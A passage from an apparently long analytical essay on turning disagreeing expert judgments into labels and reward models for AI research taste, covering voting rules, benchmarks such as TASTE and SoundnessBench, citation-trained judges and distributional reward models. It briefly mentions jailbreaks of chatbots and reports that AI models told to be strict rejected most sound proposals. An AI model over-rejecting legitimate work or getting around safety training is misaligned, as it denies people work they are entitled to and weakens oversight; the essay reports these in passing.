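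Minimising the absolute error gives the median instead, which is 5 for A and 3 for both B and D. The two 7s for B then have little effect, since B's median would still be 3 if they were 4s.

Majority voting labels A the winner over B whether three of five reviewers prefer it or all five do. A Bradley–Terry model trained on this label can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the two rewards. The loss falls from 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 to 0.007 at a gap of 5, and only a separate limit on the rewards or on the length of training stops the gap from growing.

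Pooling keeps all five verdicts, three for A and two for B, so the best fit gives A a 60% chance of winning. That probability corresponds to the reward gap of about 0.41 (ln 1.5) from the first section.

| Method | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Median score | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Majority contests won (a tie counts half) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward from pooled comparisons | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |

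All four methods put A first, but they differ in how they handle strong opinions. Suppose the scale went up to 10 and reviewers 1 and 2 gave B a 9. B's mean would rise to 5.4, above A's, while the other three rows would stay the same because they don't depend on how much the two reviewers like B.

The choice of training loss partly determines how much a minority counts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit rules for combining people's preferences. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many prominent AI developers convert comparisons to majority labels before training. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win.

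### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

Pooling corresponds to a different voting rule, the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count when raters have different preferences and the model doesn't know who is rating. With three ideas, each reviewer gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last, and tied ideas share the points.

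| Idea | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 4 | Reviewer 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |

An idea's points equal the number of comparisons it wins. Each idea is in ten comparisons, two per reviewer, and A wins six. If the model predicted fewer than six wins for A, raising A's reward would improve the fit, so at the best fit each idea's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Predicted wins increase with reward, so an idea with more actual wins must have a higher reward.

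The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can assign any reward to each idea. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly.

A Borda count can overrule a majority, and the result can depend on which other ideas are in the data. Suppose three reviewers prefer X to Y and two prefer Y to X, so X wins by 3 points to 2. Now suppose the data also includes Z, a weaker version of Y that all five reviewers rank just below Y. Y gains a point from every reviewer, but X gains a point only from the three who prefer it to Z. Y now wins by 7 to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk with language models, which often produce many slightly different versions of the same answer.

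They also describe Borda as a rule that favours broadly acceptable options over polarising ones. This fits the running example, in which nobody ranks A last. But a different panel could produce the same pooled data with A as the most divisive of the three ideas. If three reviewers rank A first, two rank it last, and opinion on B and D is evenly split, A again beats both B and D by 3 to 2, and the Borda totals are again 6, 4.5 and 4.5.

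Once a developer deletes the reviewers' identities, these percentages don't show which panel produced them. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that infinitely many mixtures of raters can fit the same pooled percentages.

Comparisons also don't record how strong a preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US pay for college. The information matters a great deal to the low-income minority. Mentioning the grants would benefit users more on average, but pooled comparisons favour leaving them out. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

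*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this kind of loss by dividing the best achievable average benefit by the average benefit the trained policy delivers. If we treat review scores as benefits, choosing A, with a mean of 5.0, over B, with a mean of 5.4, gives a distortion of 1.08. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they don't conclude that the strongest feelings should always prevail.

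### The argument for averaging

The usual argument for averaging has three premises:

1. Each idea has one true merit.
2. Each reviewer's score is that merit plus an error, and the errors are independent and average out to zero.
3. The label should estimate the true merit.

If all three are true, averaging five reviewers' scores cuts the typical error by more than half. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled comparisons rank ideas in the same order as the mean under a slightly stronger condition, which is that the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every idea. The running example doesn't seem to meet this condition, because A's scores don't vary at all and B's vary a lot.

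Lee and Kuhn gave reasons to doubt the first premise for research, and there is also evidence against it from simpler tasks. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, and that noise alone couldn't explain it. If there is still one right answer, and a stable group of raters keeps making the same error, then their errors aren't independent and the second premise fails instead.

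A prejudice shared by the whole field is the most serious problem for the second premise. If every reviewer has the same bias b, and their individual errors have variance σ², then for n reviewers

average squared error of the mean = b² + σ²/n

Adding reviewers reduces only the second term. Suppose a proposal deserves a 6, but the field undervalues its method by 1.5 points, and reviewers' individual errors have a standard deviation of 1.5. The typical error is 2.1 points with one reviewer, 1.6 with five and 1.5 with 100. The mean of 100 reviews is a precise estimate of 4.5, which is 1.5 points too low. A reviewer who doesn't share the prejudice and gives the proposal a 6 is right, but that score counts as a 1.5-point error when the mean is used as the label. High agreement wouldn't reveal this shared bias, just as it wouldn't reveal the possible penalty for novelty in Boudreau and colleagues'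 grant competition.

Whether the third premise holds depends on what the label is for. An estimate of merit is reasonable if a funder has to choose one project. But a developer who wants a policy to explore several promising directions may also need to know which ideas have strong support from a well-informed reviewer, and even a perfect estimate of the average wouldn't show that.

Averaging could instead be defended as a fair compromise rather than a measure of merit. This makes some sense for a chatbot, because the people who rate its answers resemble its users, and each of them can reasonably expect an equal say. It is less convincing for research, which mainly benefits people other than the reviewers. For example, a medical proposal that satisfies every reviewer may help patients less than one that three reviewers disliked.

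### One set of weights for a whole community

Averaging can sometimes help unusual work. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, begin with a case in which a few reviewers reject a highly novel paper that the community as a whole would have welcomed, because those reviewers care much more about extensive experiments. They propose learning how the community usually turns criteria scores into an overall recommendation and applying that rule to every review.

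They tried this on 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers submitted to IJCAI 2017, an AI conference. Reviewers scored originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality from 1 to 10, and gave an overall recommendation on the same scale. The method finds the single function that maps the five scores to a recommendation and fits the reviewers' own recommendations as closely as possible. The only restriction is that higher criteria scores can never lower the recommendation.

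If two reviewers gave a proposal the same criteria scores but weighted them differently, the learned function would give both reviews the same recommendation. Reviewers would still score a proposal's originality, but the function would set its weight.

Since peer review has no known correct scores, Noothigattu and colleagues chose a measure of closeness that meets three requirements. If all reviewers recommend the same score for a paper, the result must equal that score. A paper with better recommendations than another must not get a lower result. Reviewers must not be able to pull the result toward their own view by misreporting it. Within the family of measures they studied, only the sum of absolute errors satisfies all three. If everyone reviews every paper and agrees on the criteria scores, this measure gives each paper its median recommendation.

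The mean fails the last requirement. In the running example, reviewer 1 could make B the winner by giving A a 1 instead of a 5, which would lower A's mean to 4.2 but leave its median at 5.

When Noothigattu and colleagues used the learned function to select as many papers as the conference had accepted, 79.2% of their selection matched the real one, so about 135 of the 649 accepted papers would have been different. They believe their selection is better because it represents the community's opinion, but they had no independent measure of quality to test this. Technical quality and significance strongly influenced the learned recommendations, while writing and relevance mattered only when they were very good or very bad.

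The method protects novel work only if reviewers who undervalue novelty are in the minority. If most of the community undervalues it, the method applies the majority's weights even to reviews by people who disagree. Changing those weights by instructing reviewers is also difficult. Noothigattu and colleagues report that many reviewers ignored instructions from the chairs of another conference, AAAI 2013, that were meant to favour "exciting but imperfect papers". They also suggest learning separate functions for different parts of a community, such as theoretical and applied researchers, but leave this as an open problem.

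Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, object that the median ignores too much. If four reviewers give one paper 8, 8, 8 and 3 and another 8, 8, 8 and 9, both papers get an 8, so the lone critic and the lone champion have no effect. They would require a paper with strictly better recommendations to get a strictly better result. But they prove that any method that meets this requirement, respects unanimous recommendations and has no sudden jumps will sometimes reward misreporting. Such a method would let a lone champion raise a paper's result, but it would also let a reviewer do so by pretending to be one.

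They also question the assumption that reviewers agree on the criteria scores. If that assumption fails, the method's output can change abruptly, so a reviewer can gain a lot by misreporting slightly. Lee's figures on originality and methodology suggest that real reviewers agree poorly on such scores. The organisers of AAAI 2022 used the approach more cautiously, to identify reviews that seemed to weight the criteria unusually.

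### Reward models on split verdicts

In theory, pooling should make a reward model less confident about contested ideas. The model gives A only a 60% chance of beating B, but would give A a much higher chance of beating an idea that everyone dislikes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with chatbot answers, using two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. Annotators preferred different answers, and more than slightly, in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. More than 75% of the disagreements involved taste or interpretation, such as how long or technical an answer should be or what an unclear request meant.

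They then trained Bradley–Terry models and measured their confidence on new pairs. The table gives the average probability that the models assigned to the answer they preferred in MultiPref.

| Test pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed | 79% | 67% |
| Annotators disagreed | 80% | 66% |
| Annotators had strong and opposite preferences | 82% | 69% |

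Training on every annotation made the model less confident overall, but not especially about the split pairs. In HelpSteer2, the same kind of model was slightly less confident about split pairs, at 68% compared with 72%.

The theoretical 60% applies to ideas whose comparisons are in the training data. For new items, a model has to predict from the text where raters will disagree. A single score also conveys little about disagreement, because a small gap between two scores can mean either that raters disagree or that they all find the two answers about equally good.

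When Zhang and colleagues used small reward gaps to detect disagreement, the single-score models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models that predicted a spread of scores reached up to 0.65. Asking a language model to judge the answers directly didn't reveal disagreement either, since it picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs where raters were split and 73% of those where they agreed.

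*Whose Gold?* (2026), a later study of MultiPref, found that the majority of experts and the majority of crowd workers preferred opposite answers in 9.2% of comparisons. The two groups still ranked the dataset's six chatbots in the same order, because the differences cancelled out in the average. But a reward model learns from individual comparisons, so about one label in eleven would depend on which group the developer hired.

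These studies concern chatbot answers, and people may disagree about an answer's length for different reasons than they disagree about a research proposal. Still, nothing obvious would prevent the same problem in a reward model for research trained the same way.

### Acceptable ideas that lose

A comparison produces a loser even when the reviewer would be happy with both options. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants could accept as many options as they liked. Twenty Malaysians judged AI answers to 107 questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each question had three answers and three participants. The paper's example of a question with two acceptable answers is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

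For 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of participants. A label that records only the most accepted answer discards the others. Labeling this way removed 80% of the acceptances for answers in one of the three positions, although a majority had accepted those answers on 73 of the 107 questions.

The 79% is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers that most participants accepted. The result therefore shows that participants were easy to satisfy, but not that they agreed on particular alternatives. In addition, 41% of the questions had no single most accepted answer, so the winner depended on an arbitrary rule. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so they couldn't measure how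 the discarded answers would have affected one.

Their basic point would hold without the 79% figure. If three reviewers would fund both of two proposals but slightly prefer the same one, a comparison records three losses for the other, just as it would if they thought it worthless. Asking reviewers whether they would fund each proposal, as well as which one they prefer, would distinguish the two cases.

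This would do little for contested ideas if the developer then merged the answers by majority vote. If a score of 5 or more means a reviewer would fund the idea, all five reviewers would fund A, but only two would fund B and only two would fund D.

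## How current research-taste datasets arrive at a single answer

Some developers of research-taste datasets ask experts to discuss their disagreements and then keep only the clearest verdicts. Others use citations or journal decisions as the verdict of a whole field instead of collecting reviews. Both methods give each item one right answer and omit the views of experts who would have answered differently. Developers rarely just average a handful of reviews.

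### Discussion and filtering in TASTE

Baig and colleagues released TASTE in August 2026 to test whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. After several rounds of selection, mostly by AI models, 135 proposals remained, three for each of 45 questions.

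Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four researchers worked on each question. They first scored the proposals alone, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revised their scores. The two pairs didn't discuss the question with each other, so each pair's scores can serve as a check on the other's.

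The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which went from 53% to 49%, when coin flips would give 50%. Agreement rose only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, where it was 68%, up from 59%. These were roughly a fifth of the total, or about 60 comparisons, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way and the increase could be chance. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave just 57% agreement, which Baig and colleagues take as a sign that discussion adds something averaging doesn't. That is plausible, since a partner can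 point out a misread paragraph, but the samples are again small.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept judgments made after discussion and with strong confidence, in which a researcher's scores for two proposals differed by at least two points. They also compared proposals across questions, which brought the total to 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. To estimate how well a human expert would do, they took a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person who set the label. The winners under these scores matched the labels 77% of the time.

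The 77% figure is fairly sensitive to such choices. Dropping different pairs to satisfy the cap gives figures from 70% to 82%. A more common measure, which requires another researcher to have scored both proposals in a pair, gives 83%, but Baig and colleagues could apply it to only 50 of the 92 pairs.

The labels also come from very few people. Each one records a single researcher's preference, and two of the ten researchers set 38 and 27 of the 92 labels. Four set none, because none of their judgments combined strong confidence with a wide enough gap. This requirement excludes cautious researchers from setting the right answers, however good their judgment is.

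### Which disagreements a filter should remove

Of the 129 disagreements in the recorded discussions, 37% came from misreadings, missed earlier work, confusing text or uncertainty about how fully a proposal had to answer its question. A dataset loses little by removing these disagreements, because the researchers would want to correct most of them.

Another 23% of disagreements arose because researchers expected different empirical results. One of them may well be wrong, but nobody knows which until somebody runs the experiment. A further 21% arose because researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently, and these disagreements may have no right answer. A filter that removes either kind makes the labels more consistent by deleting considered opinions. The remaining 19% had other causes.

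Discussion can correct a misreading without resolving a difference of opinion, but a rule based on confidence and score gaps can't distinguish the two. In one recorded case, a researcher preferred a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. Her partner found it unoriginal and preferred another proposal. They agreed to disagree, and she then scored the two proposals equally while he kept a slight preference for his choice. Neither result reaches the two-point gap the benchmark requires, so it leaves out a disagreement that the discussion had made clearer.

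A strongly held minority opinion can still determine the label, because the rule uses only one researcher's scores. In the running example, reviewers 1 and 2 put idea B two points above A, and the other three put A two points above B. Any of the five could set the label, depending on who felt confident. Minority opinions seem to have set some of the labels in TASTE. On 16 of the 92 pairs, the other researchers' scores mostly favoured the proposal labelled as worse. But the labels don't show which answers are in dispute.

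The evidence on unusual proposals is mixed. Before the ten researchers saw any proposals, the selection process favoured those resembling the human-written ones. Baig and colleagues thought this improved quality but reduced novelty, so the strangest ideas may never have reached the researchers. Among the proposals that did, however, the labels tended to favour those AI models rated as more novel and less tractable. Keeping only confident verdicts evidently doesn't have to favour safe projects.

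### Objections to the comparison with AI models

The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, which is only just distinguishable from chance with so few pairs. When it could see the questions, it scored 69% on pairs of proposals written for different questions but 31% on pairs written for the same one. Models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question better, although both they and the researchers were instructed not to focus on this.

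Some readers objected that the researchers could discuss their judgments while the models couldn't. The benchmark's creators agreed that it would be more precise to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. But they thought it fairer to vary how long a model reasons than to simulate a debate, because a good reasoning model should make better use of the time by reasoning on its own. With more reasoning, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60%, while other models improved less consistently or not at all.

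Another reader calculated that each proposal got about ten minutes of a researcher's time, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. This is a serious problem for the labels, because a researcher with time to look up related work would avoid some of the errors that the discussions exposed.

Another worry was that companies would use the benchmark to improve models' research taste in general, which would speed up AI development as well as safety work. The creators replied that success on one hard-to-check task may not carry over to others, and that if it carried over easily, models would probably be much better already. They conceded that it might carry over more in future.

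### Keeping only the papers reviewers agree about

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) selected directly for reviewer agreement when they built *SoundnessBench*, which tests whether models can recognise an experiment that couldn't support its intended conclusion. From 35,209 ICLR submissions, they kept papers whose reviewers gave similar soundness scores, with a standard deviation below 15% on a normalised scale. They labelled a paper high if its average score was 3 or more out of 4 and low if it was 2 or less, and dropped the rest. An AI model then removed the results to turn each paper back into a proposal. The benchmark contains only 1,099 proposals, about 3% of the submissions.

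If we convert these thresholds to the seven-point scale of the running example, idea A's five 5s barely qualify it for a high label. B and D are excluded from the dataset because their reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of about a third of the scale. A model trained on such data would learn that A is good but nothing about B or D.

Even this much agreement doesn't guarantee that another researcher will agree. Twelve machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals, one researcher per proposal, without seeing the results. Ho and colleagues' published percentages imply that these researchers agreed with the label on 260 proposals, or 80%. They agreed with 92% of the low labels but only 58% of the high ones. The original reviewers had seen the finished papers, and good results may have reassured them about the methods. But a new reviewer can also reject a proposal that several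 others approved.

With ordinary instructions, the 12 AI models in the study approved an average of 74% of the low-soundness proposals. When Ho and colleagues told them to be strict, the models approved only 20% of these but recognised just 36% of the high-soundness ones. The filter removed contested proposals, so the benchmark can't show how the models would handle them.

### Citations as the verdict

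Tong and colleagues use citation counts instead of reviewers' judgments. To train their Scientific Judge, released in March 2026, they paired papers from the same subfield and around the same date, and marked the more-cited paper as better. They kept a pair only if the papers differed by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 100 and 75 citations would be dropped, because the gap is only 25% of the higher count. The filtered dataset has 720,341 training pairs, 83% of them in physics. The judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, reasons about them and picks one. Training rewards it for picking the more-cited paper.

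The version with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, counting only pairs where it gave the correct answer with the papers in either order. But the test pairs were more clear-cut than the training pairs, with citation counts that differed by at least 32 and by at least 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking got 81.6% without this training, which is within the margin of error. A strong general model has apparently already learned most of what this training offers about which papers become popular.

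The trained judge also picked the paper with higher review scores in 88.5% of ICLR pairs, and the paper with more online attention in 86.3% of pairs from another set. Tong and colleagues see this as evidence of general scientific judgment. The results could equally reflect a general sense of what research communities like. The tests can't separate the two explanations because they all use a community's approval as the right answer.

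Scientific Thinker, the policy that learns from this judge, reads a paper and proposes several follow-up ideas. A smaller version of the judge compares the ideas in a round-robin tournament. Each idea's reward is its win rate, so the size of each victory doesn't matter, as with majority labels. If the judge always picks the idea most reviewers prefer, idea A gets the maximum reward of 1 in a group with B and D, although only one of the five reviewers ranks it first.

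A majority of three other AI models chose the 30-billion-parameter Thinker's ideas over those of its starting model 81.5% of the time. But a policy trained with the judge model before that judge had learned from citation data already won 73.0% of the time. Most of the gain over 50% therefore came from training against an AI judge of any kind, and the citation data added 8.5 points. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas, and they leave better recognition of distinctive and diverse ideas to future work.

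### Journal decisions as the verdict

Citations build up over years and depend partly on where a paper appears and who its authors know. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, therefore prefer to rate a paper by which journal accepted it, a judgment available at publication. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers with help from experts in each field, then trained models to predict an article's tier from only its research question and theory.

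In management research, their best model placed 59.2% of 120 articles in the right tier, where guessing would give 25%. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2% individually. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 articles where the vote wasn't tied. Agreement among the experts was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.047, but rose to 0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. The experts seem to have roughly agreed on which articles were better but set the boundaries between tiers differently.

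Gong and colleagues argue that a field's many unreliable decisions add up to a consistent standard, which a model can learn even though no individual can state it. But their comparison with editors favors the model, which was trained on 4,479 examples of what it had to predict, while the editors were judging ideas. Journals also decide on whole papers, so an editor could correctly call an idea mediocre even though excellent data later got it into a top journal. The result shows that journal tiers can be predicted from a short description, but not that the model has better taste than the editors.

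The study also gives a reason to be careful with TASTE's confidence filter, because the management experts' confidence didn't predict whether they were right.

A journal tier is an even cruder record of opinion than an average score. Two papers in the same journal get the same label even if referees disagreed about one and all liked the other. Journals also select for things other than the quality of the idea. Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals*, found that success was associated with prestigious institutions, larger teams and certain topics and countries. These associations were generally stronger in the editors' first screening than in peer review. Gong and colleagues removed authors' names from their descriptions, but a model can still learn which topics editors favour.

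Kappas between the trained models were 0.50 to 0.60, about ten times those between the experts, so an idea that one model undervalues would probably be undervalued by the others too. The standard they learn also goes out of date. A model trained on papers from 2015–2020 was right about only 46.7% of the recent articles and rated far too many of them exceptional, while the same model trained on newer papers was right about 58.3%.

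### Whether citation rewards help unconventional work

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, claim that training on citations can correct reviewers' bias against "novel or unconventional work". Their system first learns to write reviews from human examples. It then learns to give ratings that match later citations, using this reward:

reward = 10 − 1.8 × |rating − target| + bonus

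The target is the paper's citation count divided by five, capped at 10. The bonus is 4 points if the paper has more than 150 citations and the model rated it 7 or higher. For a paper with 200 citations, a rating of 8 earns 10 − 3.6 + 4 = 10.4. For a paper with 10 citations, the target is 2, so the same rating earns 1, the lowest possible reward.

Rasool and colleagues tested the system on the 1,000 most-cited papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for the human reviewers. It rated 10.2% of the high-impact papers at least 7, while the reviewers rated 1.8% that high.

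These results are weak evidence about unconventional work, because the study doesn't measure how unconventional a paper is. Its most-cited example is a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, and the next is a method for jailbreaking chatbots. Both are on very popular topics. Some of the improvement may also come from the system scoring papers higher in general. On average, it rated the 1,000 papers almost a point higher than the reviewers did, and it rated even the 100 least-cited papers 0.31 points higher.

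The 10.2% is also hard to interpret. Rasool and colleagues define high-impact papers as the top 12% of rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, with at least 120 citations. The top 12% would be about 280 papers, but the papers ranked 101 to 200 in their table average fewer than 47 citations.

The claim does hold in one situation, when three reviewers reject a paper that most of the field would have welcomed. Citations then reflect the field's view rather than the panel's. Applying a whole community's weights to every review, as Noothigattu and colleagues proposed, has a similar effect. But when the field itself undervalues a paper, the reward trains the model to rate it low, because the target is its low citation count. The study counts citations over only two years, so work that takes longer to gain recognition is also rated too low. Work in small subfields is at a disadvantage too,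 because Rasool and colleagues don't adjust for how much each subfield cites.

### The ceiling on accuracy

If 60% of reviewers prefer one idea and 40% prefer another, a model can match a randomly chosen reviewer at most 60% of the time, by always giving the majority's answer. Two randomly chosen reviewers would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so the model would outscore a human expert. Training a model to match reviewers as often as possible therefore trains it to always side with the majority.

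For a whole dataset, the ceiling is the average size of the majority. It can't be lower than the rate at which two reviewers agree, and it equals that rate if reviewers are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. It is highest if every pair is equally contested. For an agreement rate a, the upper limit is then

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

| Comparisons | Two reviewers agree | Ceiling for matching one reviewer |
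|---|---|---|
| TASTE, before discussion | 53% | 53–62% |
| Submissions to 46 conferences (Bao and colleagues) | 61% | 61–73% |
| TASTE, final pairs | 77% | 77–87% |

The last row is approximate, because it treats the confident researchers who set the labels as interchangeable with the others. Still, most of the rise from the first row to the last comes from changing which judgments and pairs the test includes. A model that scores 80% on the final pairs could be no better than before at judging the proposals the filter removed.

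For scores, a model's correlation with one reviewer can be at most the square root of the ICC, or about 0.45 at a single-review ICC of 0.2. Against the average of three such reviews, the limit rises to 0.65. A developer can thus report a much higher correlation for the same model by averaging more reviews for the test.

This ceiling doesn't apply to citation counts or journal tiers, because a paper has only one of each. Scientific Judge can therefore reach 82.7% even though reviewers of the same paper agree so poorly. Reviewers still disagree, but the labels don't record their disagreement, so it can't lower the model's score.

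## Reward models that predict the spread of opinion

A distributional reward model predicts the distribution of reviewers' scores for an idea, so a developer can train it without choosing one right answer per idea. The table shows what four designs would store about idea B in the running example if they had perfectly learned its scores of 7, 7, 3, 3 and 3.

| Design | Output for idea B |
|---|---|
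| Mean and variance | A mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 1.96 |
| Categorical | 60% for a score of 3 and 40% for a score of 7 |
| Generative | 32 sampled scores, about 19 near 3 and 13 near 7 |
| Calibrated ensemble | Several reward functions, with 40% of the weight on those that rank B above A |

### A mean and a variance

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that pooled comparisons amount to a Borda count, proposed distributional preference learning as a partial remedy. The simpler of their two versions is a reward model with two outputs per idea, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It treats each score as a random draw from a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, which gives

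P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The loss for each comparison is the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the actual result, as in Bradley–Terry training.

A Bradley–Terry model can fit a 60–40 split only by moving the two rewards close together. A model that also predicts a spread, σ, for each reward can fit the split by increasing σ as well. A large σ for an item moves the predictions for all of its comparisons toward 50%. This lowers the loss if reviewers are split over the item whatever they compare it with, and raises the loss if they agree.

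A mean and a variance describe B badly, because a bell curve with a mean of 4.6 peaks where B has no scores. The curve gives a 55% chance that the next reviewer's score rounds to 4, 5 or 6, although none of the five reviewers gave those scores, and only a 17% chance that it rounds to 7 or more, although two of the five gave a 7.

A panel that scored an idea 7, 5, 5, 5 and 1 would have the same mean and variance as the panel for idea B. Three of its reviewers mildly approve, one is enthusiastic and one is strongly opposed, while B has two enthusiasts and three sceptics. The model's output would be identical for both ideas, so a developer couldn't use it to find the one with more enthusiasts.

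### A probability for each score level

The other version of distributional preference learning gives each idea a probability for every level on a fixed, evenly spaced score scale. To predict the chance that A beats B, it multiplies the two ideas' probabilities for each pair of levels and adds up the products where A's level is higher, counting ties as half. The loss is again −log of the predicted probability of the actual result. In the running example, A always gets a 5, which is higher than B's 3s and lower than its 7s, so the predicted chance that A wins is 60%, the same as the real share.

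This design can represent two camps, a lone champion or a lone critic. But it has to learn more numbers from the same data, and the developer has to fix the levels in advance. If reviewers gave scores, the developer can skip comparisons and use −log of the probability the model gives to each reviewer's score as the loss. For B, this loss is lowest when the model predicts 60% for a 3 and 40% for a 7.

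Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested both versions on artificial data in which raters agreed about most options but were split over some. Both versions predicted a wide spread only for the contested options. The researchers then used a dataset of chatbot answers in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They summarized the results with r², which is the same ratio as the ICC but calculated from the model's predicted means and variances, so a lower r² means more disagreement.

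| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture, although the data didn't show which instruction each rater had followed. But detecting a difference in instructions is easier than detecting differences of opinion among people who follow the same one.

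The two versions also give very different r² values for the same data, such as 0.89 and 0.63 for helpfulness. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63% between annotators of this dataset, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.40 if scores follow a bell curve. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because r² also counts differences between answers to different prompts. Still, the models probably underestimated how much people disagreed.

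### Why comparisons don't fix the spread

Models trained on comparisons can get the size of the spread wrong because many spreads fit the same comparisons. Suppose all reviewers give A the same score, and 60% of them prefer A to B. This fits a gap of 0.4 between the means and a standard deviation of 1.58 for B, since Φ(0.4/1.58) is 60%. A gap of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.158 fit equally well. On a seven-point scale, reviewers disagree about B in the first case, but almost all give it nearly the same score in the second.

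*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and collecting more comparisons doesn't solve it.

The same is true of the reviewers' own scores. If every score in the running example moved halfway toward 5, B would have 6, 6, 4, 4 and 4, and D would have 3.5, 4, 4, 6 and 6. No reviewer's preference between any two ideas would change, but every spread would be half as wide. The categorical version has this problem too, because its loss depends only on the order of the levels, and their even spacing is an assumption.

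Comparisons can in principle show that B is more contested than A, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number doesn't change which idea has the wider spread. In practice, there may be too few win rates to tell. Three ideas give three win rates, but the model has to estimate three means and three standard deviations, and fixing the zero point and the unit still leaves four unknowns. Five ideas give ten win rates for eight unknowns, which is usually enough if scores follow bell curves. If reviewers only compare ideas on the same topic, each topic has its own zero point and unit, so the comparisons can't show whether one topic is more contested than another.

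### Anchoring the scale with coarse labels

Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two yes-or-no labels per item, one for whether its quality is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold. For research, a reviewer could judge whether an idea is worth discussing (at least 4 out of 7, say) and whether it deserves funding (at least 6).

Suppose 69% of reviewers put an idea above the first threshold and 31% above the second. On a bell curve, these shares place the thresholds half a standard deviation below and half a standard deviation above the mean. The thresholds are two points apart, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 5. If the shares were 93% and 7%, the mean would still be 5, but the standard deviation would be only about 0.7. In general, with z₁ and z₂ as the values at which Φ equals the two shares,

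σ = (high threshold − low threshold) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = low threshold + σ × z₁

The training loss has two parts. The first is a comparison loss that replaces the majority label with the share of raters who preferred each item. The second is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the item's labelled band (low, middle or high), multiplied by a weight that was 0.1 in the main experiments.

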